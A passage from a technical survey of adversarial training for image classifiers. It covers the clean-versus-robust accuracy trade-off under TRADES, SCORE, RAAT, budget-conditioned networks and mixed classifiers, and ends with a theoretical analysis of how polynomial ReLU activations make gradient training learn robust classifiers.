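$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $q(x)$ is the list of the network's class probabilities for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i q_i(x)\ln\frac{q_i(x)}{q_i(x+\delta)}$, which is zero only when $q(x)$ and $q(x+\delta)$ are identical. A larger β penalizes changes in prediction more heavily relative to mistakes on clean images. Both terms are smooth substitutes for error counts, which change in jumps and so provide no gradient for training to follow.

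The second term contains no label, so training searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, whether or not the clean prediction was right. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so a search that started there would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from a copy of the image with a small amount of random noise added.

Plain adversarial training has only the loss on the perturbed image, and no weight to adjust. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on a clean image and 0.4 on its worst perturbed version. It could instead give 0.5 to both, which is steadier but no longer favours the right answer on the clean image. The objectives score the two options as follows, and training prefers the lower loss:

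| Objective | Loss with 0.6 clean, 0.4 perturbed | Loss with 0.5 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Plain adversarial training gives up the correct clean prediction, and so does TRADES once β exceeds about 2.25.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β shrinks to zero and towards the second as β grows.

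They also varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65 |
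| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 |

As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.18. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.39, which is close to the reported spread between runs. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%.

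### The objection to constant predictions

The second term of TRADES is zero only if the network's probabilities stay the same for every perturbation within the budget. Plain adversarial training similarly pushes the network toward full confidence in the label on every perturbed copy. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this is too much invariance, because the evidence for a label can weaken while the label stays the same.

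Let $\pi(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image, and suppose that "cat" has a probability of 0.9 at $x$ and 0.6 at a nearby image $x'$. "Cat" is the best answer for both. But the usual robust loss compares the prediction at $x'$ with the truth at $x$, so a network that knew the true probabilities and answered 0.6 would pay a penalty of 0.23. A perfect model of the data is therefore not the best model by this measure. Pang and colleagues replace the target with the truth at the perturbed image:

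$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)\right] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x+\delta)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Pang and colleagues call the new quantity the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. A classifier that outputs the true class probabilities brings SCORE to zero and also has the highest clean accuracy, so the two aims no longer conflict. When robust errors are counted directly, the aims agree only if the most probable class stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. Pang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for images. It fails in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack reverses the more probable class of most examples, so redefining the error cannot remove the trade-off there.

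Nobody knows $\pi$ for photographs, and Pang and colleagues found that estimates of its gradient were too noisy to train on. They looked instead for a link between SCORE and the usual loss. If a true distance takes the place of the KL divergence, the triangle inequality gives

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C,$$

where $C$ is the average of the largest change in $\pi$ within the budget. Lowering the usual loss tightens the upper bound on SCORE at first. Once the usual loss falls below $C$, lowering it further raises the lower bound, because the network has become smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE began to rise at about that point. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting and do not call it conclusive.

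Training with plain distances worked poorly in their tests, but training with the squared Euclidean distance, for which they prove a similar bound, worked well. They therefore propose replacing the KL divergence with the squared error between lists of probabilities. The table gives their results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs, with a cap on the squared error. The larger network is a wide ResNet trained with a million generated images, and its first row for each dataset comes from earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues.

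| Dataset and network | Objective | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain, KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain, squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES (β = 6), KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES (β = 6), squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | TRADES, KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
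| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | TRADES (β = 4), squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | TRADES, KL | 60.46% | 33.49% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | TRADES (β = 4), squared error | 63.99% | 33.65% |

When TRADES uses the KL divergence, its clean accuracy is 1.0 point lower than that of plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is 0.75 points higher. Replacing the KL divergence with the squared error raises clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points and slightly raises robust accuracy in every case.

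Part of the gain on the wide ResNets may come from β. Pang and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 3 on a smaller wide ResNet, also trained with generated images and the squared error. Clean accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 60.8%. A value of β that suits a small network with little data can thus reduce clean accuracy on a larger one without improving robust accuracy.

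These experiments support the squared error more than they support the objection to invariance. The new loss still compares the prediction on a perturbed image with the label or prediction for the clean one, so it trains the model to give the same answer throughout the perturbation budget and changes only how deviations are penalised. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

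### Robust Alignment

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that also tries to let predictions vary within the budget. The researchers first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out training images very close to the decision boundary, which the model labelled correctly but misclassified under perturbations of a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the perturbations on these images, or removing them, hardly affected the final robust accuracy, and a suitable weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the remaining images sharply reduced robustness.

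Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), changes plain adversarial training in two ways:

1. It first attacks each training image with a tenth of the budget. If the network then gives a wrong label, it trains on this weakly perturbed copy. Otherwise it trains on a copy perturbed with the full budget.
2. It makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies in a random proportion. An additional loss term penalises any difference between the prediction for the blend and the same blend of the two clean predictions. The term applies only to images that the network labels correctly.

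According to their analysis, for very small perturbations the additional term penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output but not the first. Predictions may therefore change with the image, provided they change at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between distances among images and distances among the network's internal representations, and a steady rate of change should reduce this mismatch.

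The RAAT experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, with a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet. The attacks were PGD with 10 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255 in the main tests. The baselines included plain adversarial training, TRADES with β = 6, MART and Cons-AT. MART resembles TRADES but concentrates its consistency penalty on images for which the network gives the correct class a low probability. Cons-AT trains the network to make matching predictions on two attacked copies of the same image. RAAT++ is a version of RAAT that uses MART's loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

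| Dataset and network | Plain | TRADES | MART | Cons-AT | RAAT | RAAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 79.70 / 47.50 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 | 82.80 / 52.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 49.83 / 25.00 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 53.12 / 25.32 |
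| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 | 58.30 / 28.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 39.70 / 17.18 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 | 41.69 / 17.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide ResNet | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 | 47.96 / 22.12 |

RAAT still outperforms plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, but by a smaller margin. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT gained 2.74 points under 10-step PGD, 2.56 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.20 under AutoAttack. Across all six rows, the gain under AutoAttack lies between 0.5 and 1.3 points. Clean accuracy rose by up to 2.0 points and never fell by more than 0.1.

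The evidence that RAAT improves on Cons-AT is weaker. RAAT's robust accuracy is higher in all six rows, but in four of them the gain is less than 0.3 points, which is about the spread between runs. Its clean accuracy is lower than Cons-AT's in two rows, by 0.80 and 0.95 points. RAAT++ has the best results under PGD on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy is more than 3 points below that of plain adversarial training on both networks. It is also less robust than the simpler RAAT under AutoAttack on every dataset with the ResNet-18.

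Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. On CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 89.17% clean accuracy and 67.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.76% and 66.36% for plain adversarial training. They also added their two changes to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, on another 18-layer network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and robust accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%.

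RAAT thus achieves a slightly better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. Most of the loss in clean accuracy remains, since a ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The gains also do not establish that mismatched representations cause the trade-off, because weaker perturbations on difficult images and an additional smoothing term could help for other reasons.

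### Training for a range of budgets

A researcher can also move a network along the curve by changing the budget used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, cite work by Gowal and colleagues in which plain adversarial training matched the trade-offs of TRADES in this way. Their own ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 show how large the effect is. Here every network faces AutoAttack at 8/255, whatever budget it trained with:

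| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% |

Training at a single budget can also make a network too specialised in resisting perturbations of particular sizes. Teymourian and colleagues found an extreme case after one-step training at 8/255 had failed through catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under one-step attacks was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller attack should be easier to resist. Varying the step size during training made this failure less likely.

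In September 2026, Hou and Liu proposed a single network to replace a collection of specialists. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) receives the budget ε as a second input, next to the image. A fixed set of sine and cosine functions turns ε into a longer vector, and a small additional network converts this vector into two numbers for each channel of an intermediate layer, a scale $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ and a shift $B(\varepsilon)$. The layer's output $F(x)$ then becomes

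$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\,F(x) + B(\varepsilon).$$

All budgets share the other weights, so the additions increase the number of parameters in a ResNet-18 by only 4.6%. During training, the procedure draws a budget at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with a higher probability for 0, attacks the image within that budget and gives the network the budget as an input. The scales become smaller as the input budget grows, which damps the network's internal signals.

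Hou and Liu tested TCN on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet. At each test budget, they gave TCN the true budget and compared it with networks trained by plain adversarial training at various budgets. They used one-step attacks, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, and reported all three for CIFAR-10. When given a budget of 0, TCN had 93.85% clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 and 94.56% on the wide ResNet, about a percentage point below standard training (95.09% and 95.37%). The next table compares TCN's robust accuracy with that of the network trained at the matching budget.

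| Network and test budget | Specialist, PGD | TCN, PGD | Specialist, AutoAttack | TCN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| ResNet-18, 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| ResNet-18, 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |
| Wide ResNet, 1/255 | 88.55% | 88.49% | 85.66% | 86.36% |
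| Wide ResNet, 2/255 | 81.91% | 82.32% | 77.53% | 76.03% |
| Wide ResNet, 4/255 | 68.66% | 68.87% | 63.09% | 52.76% |
| Wide ResNet, 8/255 | 45.09% | 46.63% | 37.51% | 24.47% |

Under PGD, TCN matches or beats the specialists at every budget. Under AutoAttack, it keeps its advantage only at 1/255, and at 8/255 it trails by 6 points on the ResNet-18 and by 13 on the wide ResNet. Hou and Liu's own figures therefore contradict their claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best baseline at every budget under all three attacks. When AutoAttack replaces PGD at 8/255, the wide version of TCN loses 22 points, while the specialist loses fewer than 8. This gap suggests that PGD works poorly on TCN, perhaps because of gradient masking.

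The clean accuracy of 93.85% and the robust accuracy at 8/255 also come from different stated budgets. A real attacker does not announce a budget, so the defender has to choose one in advance. With the stated budget fixed at 0, the ResNet-18 version has 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With the stated budget fixed at 8/255, it has 87.44% clean accuracy and 25.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training at 4/255 beats this second setting on both measures, with 88.51% and 26.78%. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown budget to future work.

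Hou and Liu's baselines look weak. Their ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74% in tests by Wang and colleagues and 48.39% in tests by Pang and colleagues, though clean accuracy was within two points. Robust overfitting may explain part of the difference, since Hou and Liu trained for 200 passes through the data and the other two groups for 110.

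The comparison on the other datasets uses PGD. The CIFAR-100 results resemble those for CIFAR-10. With the ResNet-18, TCN had 70.71% clean accuracy and 20.34% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Standard training had 75.42% clean accuracy, and the specialist for 8/255 had 20.10% accuracy under PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, TCN fell behind the specialist even under this milder attack. Its wide ResNet had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the specialist. Its clean accuracy was 68.48%, compared with 69.84% for standard training.

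### Mixing a standard and a robust network

A mixed classifier needs no announcement of the budget. It runs a standard and a robust network on every image and combines their answers. The simplest version averages the two lists of class probabilities,

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,q_{\text{rob}}(x),$$

with a weight α above one half for the robust network. This can preserve clean accuracy because the two networks may differ in confidence when they disagree.

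Suppose α is 0.75. An attacker can usually make the standard network give a wrong class a probability near 1. The mixture still gives the correct label if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is one third. On a clean image where the standard network gives the correct class a probability near 1, the mixture is right even if the robust network favors a wrong class, as long as its margin is less than one third. The mixture therefore works well if the robust network has large margins when it is right under attack and small margins when it is wrong on clean images.

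*MixedNUTS* (2024) widens this difference in confidence without further training by passing the network's scores through a nonlinear function before they become probabilities. With two classes, for example, a lead of 1 in the scores gives a lead of 0.46 in the probabilities, and a lead of 3 gives 0.91. A simple function that replaces each score lead with half its square changes these to 0.24 and 0.98. The preferred class stays the same in both cases, but the less confident answer is now below the threshold of one third, so the standard network can override it, while the more confident answer has become harder to override. The function in *MixedNUTS* has three constants, chosen by grid search. It has a negligible effect on the accuracy of each network taken separately, so the improvement in the mixture comes from the changed confidence.

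On CIFAR-10, the resulting mixture had 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. An earlier mixture, which needed an additional trained network to set the weights, had 95.23% and 68.06%. On CIFAR-100, the new mixture was more robust than the earlier one (41.80% against 38.72%) but less accurate on clean images (83.08% against 85.21%). The clean accuracies are close to those of ordinary classifiers, but the standard networks in these mixtures were pretrained on large additional datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest single network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 1.5 points lower clean accuracy than the new mixture and 4 points higher robust accuracy.

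A fair test of a mixture has to attack the combined output, since an attack on the standard network alone would barely affect the robust one. This attack can still stall, because a very confident standard network and a flat part of the nonlinear function both produce tiny gradients. An adaptive attack can avoid this by working directly on the two networks' scores. It has to push the standard network towards a wrong class and reduce the robust network's lead over that class to below the threshold, which is easier than making the robust network fail outright. Square Attack is a useful second check.

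## How a power above one changes what a ReLU network learns

Adversarial training, extra images and new objectives change the training data or the loss. Another approach keeps standard training but changes the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to arrive at some of them rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. If all of those networks are accurate on clean data but only some are robust, steering training towards a robust one need not reduce clean accuracy.

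Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed the polynomial ReLU (pReLU), which raises the output of a ReLU to a power $p$. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and an artificial problem with two classes.

### Classes made of subclasses

A class can contain several distinct groups. The class of even digits, for example, consists of zeros, twos, fours, sixes and eights. The artificial problem has $K$ such groups, or subclasses, each a small cloud of points around a centre $\mu_k$. The first $K_1$ subclasses form class +1 and the other $K_2 = K - K_1$ form class −1. An example comes from each subclass with equal probability:

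$$x = \mu_k + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{\alpha^2}{d} I\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $x$ and $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. The centres are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The training data include the class of each example but not its subclass.

The noise has a length of about $\alpha$, spread over all $d$ directions. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 1{,}000$, its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.003, while any two centres are $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. The subclass is therefore easy to identify from the inner products $a_k = \langle x, \mu_k\rangle$, called responses below. An example from the third subclass has $a_3$ close to 1 and every other response close to 0.

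### The pReLU unit

A hidden neuron with weight vector $w$ computes $\max(0, \langle x, w\rangle)$ in a ReLU network. In a pReLU network it computes

$$\frac{[\max(0, \langle x, w\rangle)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

The network multiplies the result for neuron $j$ by an output weight $v_j$, adds these products over all neurons and predicts class +1 if the sum is positive. With $p = 1$, this is an ordinary ReLU network.

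Suppose that $x$ has length 1 and makes an angle $\varphi$ of less than 90° with $w$. Then $\langle x, w\rangle = \|w\|\cos\varphi$, and

$$\frac{(\|w\|\cos\varphi)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} = \underbrace{\|w\|\cos\varphi}_{\text{ReLU output}} \times \cos^{p-1}\varphi .$$

The additional factor is 1 when the input points exactly along the weights and shrinks as the angle grows. For a neuron whose weight vector has length 1, the outputs are:

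| Angle between input and weights | $p=1$ (ReLU) | $p=2$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

Dividing by $\|w\|^{p-1}$ keeps the output proportional to the length of $w$, as in a ReLU network. Doubling every weight, including the output weights, therefore multiplies the output by four for every $p$. Many proofs about ReLU networks rely on this property, so they also apply to pReLU networks. Doubling $x$ multiplies the output by $2^p$, so the length of the input has a stronger effect than in a ReLU network.

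### Two classifiers with high clean accuracy

Min and Vidal compare two ways of solving the problem. The averaging classifier adds up the responses within each class and compares the totals:

$$F_{\text{avg}}(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{k \le K_1} a_k\Big) - \max\Big(0, \sum_{k > K_1} a_k\Big).$$

It needs only two ReLU neurons, one pointing along the average of the positive centres and one along the average of the negative centres. The other classifier has a separate neuron for each centre:

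$$F_p(x) = \sum_{k \le K_1} \max(0, a_k)^p - \sum_{k > K_1} \max(0, a_k)^p .$$

Both classifiers output exactly 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative centre, and noise rarely changes the sign. With 10 subclasses, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the averaging classifier errs only if the noise in one direction is about 100 standard deviations from its mean. Min and Vidal proved that both classifiers have close to zero error whenever $d/\alpha^2$ is much larger than $K^2 \log K$. Training for clean accuracy therefore hardly favours one over the other.

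### How far an attacker has to move an example

The two classifiers differ greatly in robustness. In an example with $K = 10$, six centres are positive and four are negative, and an attacker starts from the positive centre $\mu_1$, where $a_1 = 1$ and all other responses are zero.

To fool the averaging classifier, the attacker lowers each of the six positive responses by $s$ and raises each of the four negative responses by $s$. The totals become $1 - 6s$ and $4s$, which are equal at $s = 0.1$. The perturbation then has an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.1^2} = 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and a slightly longer one in the same direction changes the label. A perturbation of length $r$ changes the difference between the totals by at most $\sqrt{10}\,r$, so no perturbation shorter than $1/\sqrt{10}$ can change the label. For $K$ subclasses, the radius is $1/\sqrt K$.

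The radius of the classifier with one neuron per centre depends on $p$:

1. The attacker lowers $a_1$ by $u$. Lowering the other positive responses achieves nothing, because they are already zero and the ReLU ignores negative values.
2. The attacker raises the four negative responses by $t_1, \dots, t_4$. The attack reaches the decision boundary when $(1-u)^p = \sum_i t_i^p$, or equivalently when $u + \left(\sum_i t_i^p\right)^{1/p} = 1$.
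3. Let $t$ be the Euclidean length of $(t_1,\dots,t_4)$. The largest value that $\left(\sum_i t_i^p\right)^{1/p}$ can take is $c\,t$. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the attacker does best by raising all four responses equally, which gives $c = 4^{1/p - 1/2}$. For $p \ge 2$, the attacker does best by raising only one, which gives $c = 1$.
4. The shortest perturbation with $u + c\,t = 1$ has length $1/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$.

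The radius is therefore

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4^{\,2/p - 1}}} & \text{for } 1 \le p \le 2, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sqrt2}{2} \approx 0.71 & \text{for } p \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

For other numbers of subclasses, $K_2$ takes the place of the 4. The next table gives the radius at a positive centre for two cases that Min and Vidal also simulated:

| Classifier | $K=10$, 6 positive | $K=20$, 8 positive |
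|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| One neuron per centre, $p=1$ | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| One neuron per centre, $p=1.5$ | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| One neuron per centre, $p \ge 2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A power above one helps because it suppresses many small wrong responses. With $K=10$ and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can lower $a_1$ to 0.78 and raise all four negative responses to 0.22. With $p = 1$, these four add up to 0.89, which exceeds 0.78, so the classifier is wrong. With $p = 3$, the correct response contributes $0.78^3 \approx 0.47$ and the other four together contribute less than 0.05. The attacker's best alternative is to concentrate on a single wrong response, which requires a perturbation of 0.71.

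One neuron per centre is not enough without the power, because at $p = 1$ the radius falls towards zero as the number of opposing subclasses grows. The power alone is not enough either, because when the two classes have equally many subclasses, raising both totals in the averaging classifier to the same power does not change which is larger.

### Why no classifier can pass √2/2

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that no classifier can do much better than this. GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, which describes data of this kind. The midpoint between a positive and a negative centre lies exactly $\sqrt2/2$ from each. An attacker who can move an example that far can make one from either subclass look like the midpoint plus noise, so no classifier can tell which subclass it came from.

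The same argument applies to all the subclasses together. For a fixed noise vector, the classifier's outputs at the midpoints form a table with one row for each positive centre and one column for each negative centre. A positive example can stay correctly classified under attack only if every entry in its row is +1, and a negative example only if every entry in its column is −1. Every row shares an entry with every column, so the attack must succeed on all the positive examples or all the negative ones. At a budget of $\sqrt2/2$, robust error is therefore at least the share of the smaller class, or 40% with six positive and four negative subclasses.

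The classifier with the highest clean accuracy comes close to this limit. It compares the sum of $\exp(d\,a_k/\alpha^2)$ over the positive centres with the same sum over the negative ones. Since $d/\alpha^2$ is large, the largest response dominates, so the classifier in effect chooses the class of the nearest centre. A classifier can therefore have both high clean accuracy and high robustness on these data, unlike in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

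### How training turns the neurons

The classifier a network learns depends on the directions its neurons end up pointing. Min and Vidal analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from very small weights. Training then has two phases. In the first, the alignment phase, the network's output is close to zero for every example, so all examples pull on the weights with equal strength, and the neurons turn but stay short. In the second, the neurons grow longer while keeping their directions, and the network fits the labels.

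Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, and let $c_k$ be the cosine of the angle between its weights and the centre $\mu_k$. If the training examples are exactly the centres, the neuron turns towards

$$p \sum_{k:\, c_k > 0} y_k\, c_k^{\,p-1} \mu_k ,$$

where $y_k$ is the class of centre $k$. Positive centres attract the neuron and negative centres repel it. With $p=1$, every positive centre that activates the neuron attracts it equally. With a larger $p$, nearby centres attract it more strongly than distant ones.

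Suppose that only two positive centres activate the neuron, which starts 30° from $\mu_1$ and 60° from $\mu_2$:

- With $p = 1$, the pull is $\mu_1 + \mu_2$, which lies 45° from each centre. The neuron turns away from $\mu_1$ and towards the average.
- With $p = 2$, the pull is proportional to $0.87\mu_1 + 0.50\mu_2$, which is the neuron's own direction, so it does not turn.
- With $p = 3$, the pull is proportional to $0.75\mu_1 + 0.25\mu_2$, which lies only 18° from $\mu_1$. The neuron turns towards $\mu_1$, and as it does so the pull moves closer to $\mu_1$ as well.

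With more centres, the formula for the pull implies that the cosines with any two positive centres that activate the neuron change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2} = p\left(c_1^{\,p-2} - c_2^{\,p-2}\right).$$

If $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, the right-hand side is negative for $p = 1$, so the difference shrinks and the neuron approaches the average. For $p = 2$ the ratio never changes. For $p$ above 2 the ratio keeps growing until a single centre dominates. So a power of 2 is enough for the ideal classifier $F_p$ to be robust, but training finds that classifier only when the power is above 2.

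Min and Vidal's 2024 paper proves part of this for training on the exact centres. With $p=1$, a positive neuron at a small fixed angle from the average positive direction moves closer to that direction. With $p \ge 3$, it moves away, and a neuron near a single positive centre moves closer to that centre.

In the second phase, neurons that point at the same centre grow together until they fit its label. Let $z$ be their total contribution to the output at that centre, ignoring sign. Under squared loss, $z$ grows at a rate proportional to $z(1-z)$, so it rises slowly from near zero, then quickly, and levels off at 1. Once the neurons fit the label at every centre, the network computes $F_p$.

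### From conjecture to proof

Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that ReLU networks trained on such data are fragile. According to Min and Vidal, the 2023 theorem holds for any initial weights and gives a successful attack whose ℓ2 length is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, but it does not identify the classifier that training finds. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely long training and assumes a starting point at which the network already classifies the training set correctly.

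Frei and colleagues also proved that a robust ReLU network exists. Its neurons are aligned with the subclasses, and it uses a bias, a constant added before the ReLU, which can suppress small responses much as the power does. For example, subtracting 0.25 from every response before applying the ReLU gives the classifier with one neuron per centre a radius of $\sqrt2/2$, however many subclasses there are. To change the prediction by pushing $m$ wrong responses above 0.25, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $(1 + 0.25(m-1))/\sqrt{m+1}$, which is smallest at $m = 1$. Pushing the correct response below 0.25 requires a perturbation of 0.75. A ReLU network can therefore be robust on these data, but standard training does not produce a robust one.

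In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training brings a ReLU network close to $F_{\text{avg}}$, and a pReLU network close to $F_p$ for $p$ from 3 up to some unspecified limit. They assumed small noise, many examples, a wide network, small random initial weights and a long training time. They measured closeness by the largest difference between the network's output and the target classifier's over all inputs of length 1, after multiplying the network's output by a suitable positive constant.

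Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of this result in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights, logistic loss and ordinary gradient descent. After a finite number of steps, each neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. They call this feature averaging. Clean accuracy is then almost 100%, but if the centres have length 1, robust accuracy is almost zero at an ℓ2 radius proportional to $1/\sqrt K$.

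Li and colleagues' noise is larger than Min and Vidal's, with a total length about equal to that of the centres. But their theorem requires $d$ to be at least of the order of $K^{10}$ and the number of examples to be at least of the order of $K^7$. For $K = 10$, these minimums are ten billion and ten million, up to unknown constants. Li and colleagues say these requirements may be stricter than necessary, and they observed feature averaging in a simulation with $d = 3{,}072$ and only 1,000 examples.

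Min and Vidal's 2025 paper proves a version of the pReLU half for $p > 2$. Its main assumptions are:

- The loss is the squared error.
- The noise $\alpha$ is small, and $d$ is at least of the order of $1/\alpha^2$.
- Every subclass supplies the same number of training examples. This number is also at least of the order of $1/\alpha^2$, and it must not be exponentially large.
- The initial weights are tiny and balanced, which means that the size of each neuron's output weight equals the length of its weight vector. Gradient flow preserves this equality, so no output weight ever changes sign.
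- Each centre has at least one neuron with an output weight of the right sign that starts closer to it than to any other centre of its class. No neuron starts close to the border between two centres or close to the point where it would stop responding to its centre.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the network's output differs from $F_p$ by at most order $\alpha^2$ on every input of length 1 for a period during training. The network is then robust up to a radius of $\sqrt2/2$ minus a term of order $\alpha^{2/p}$. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors.

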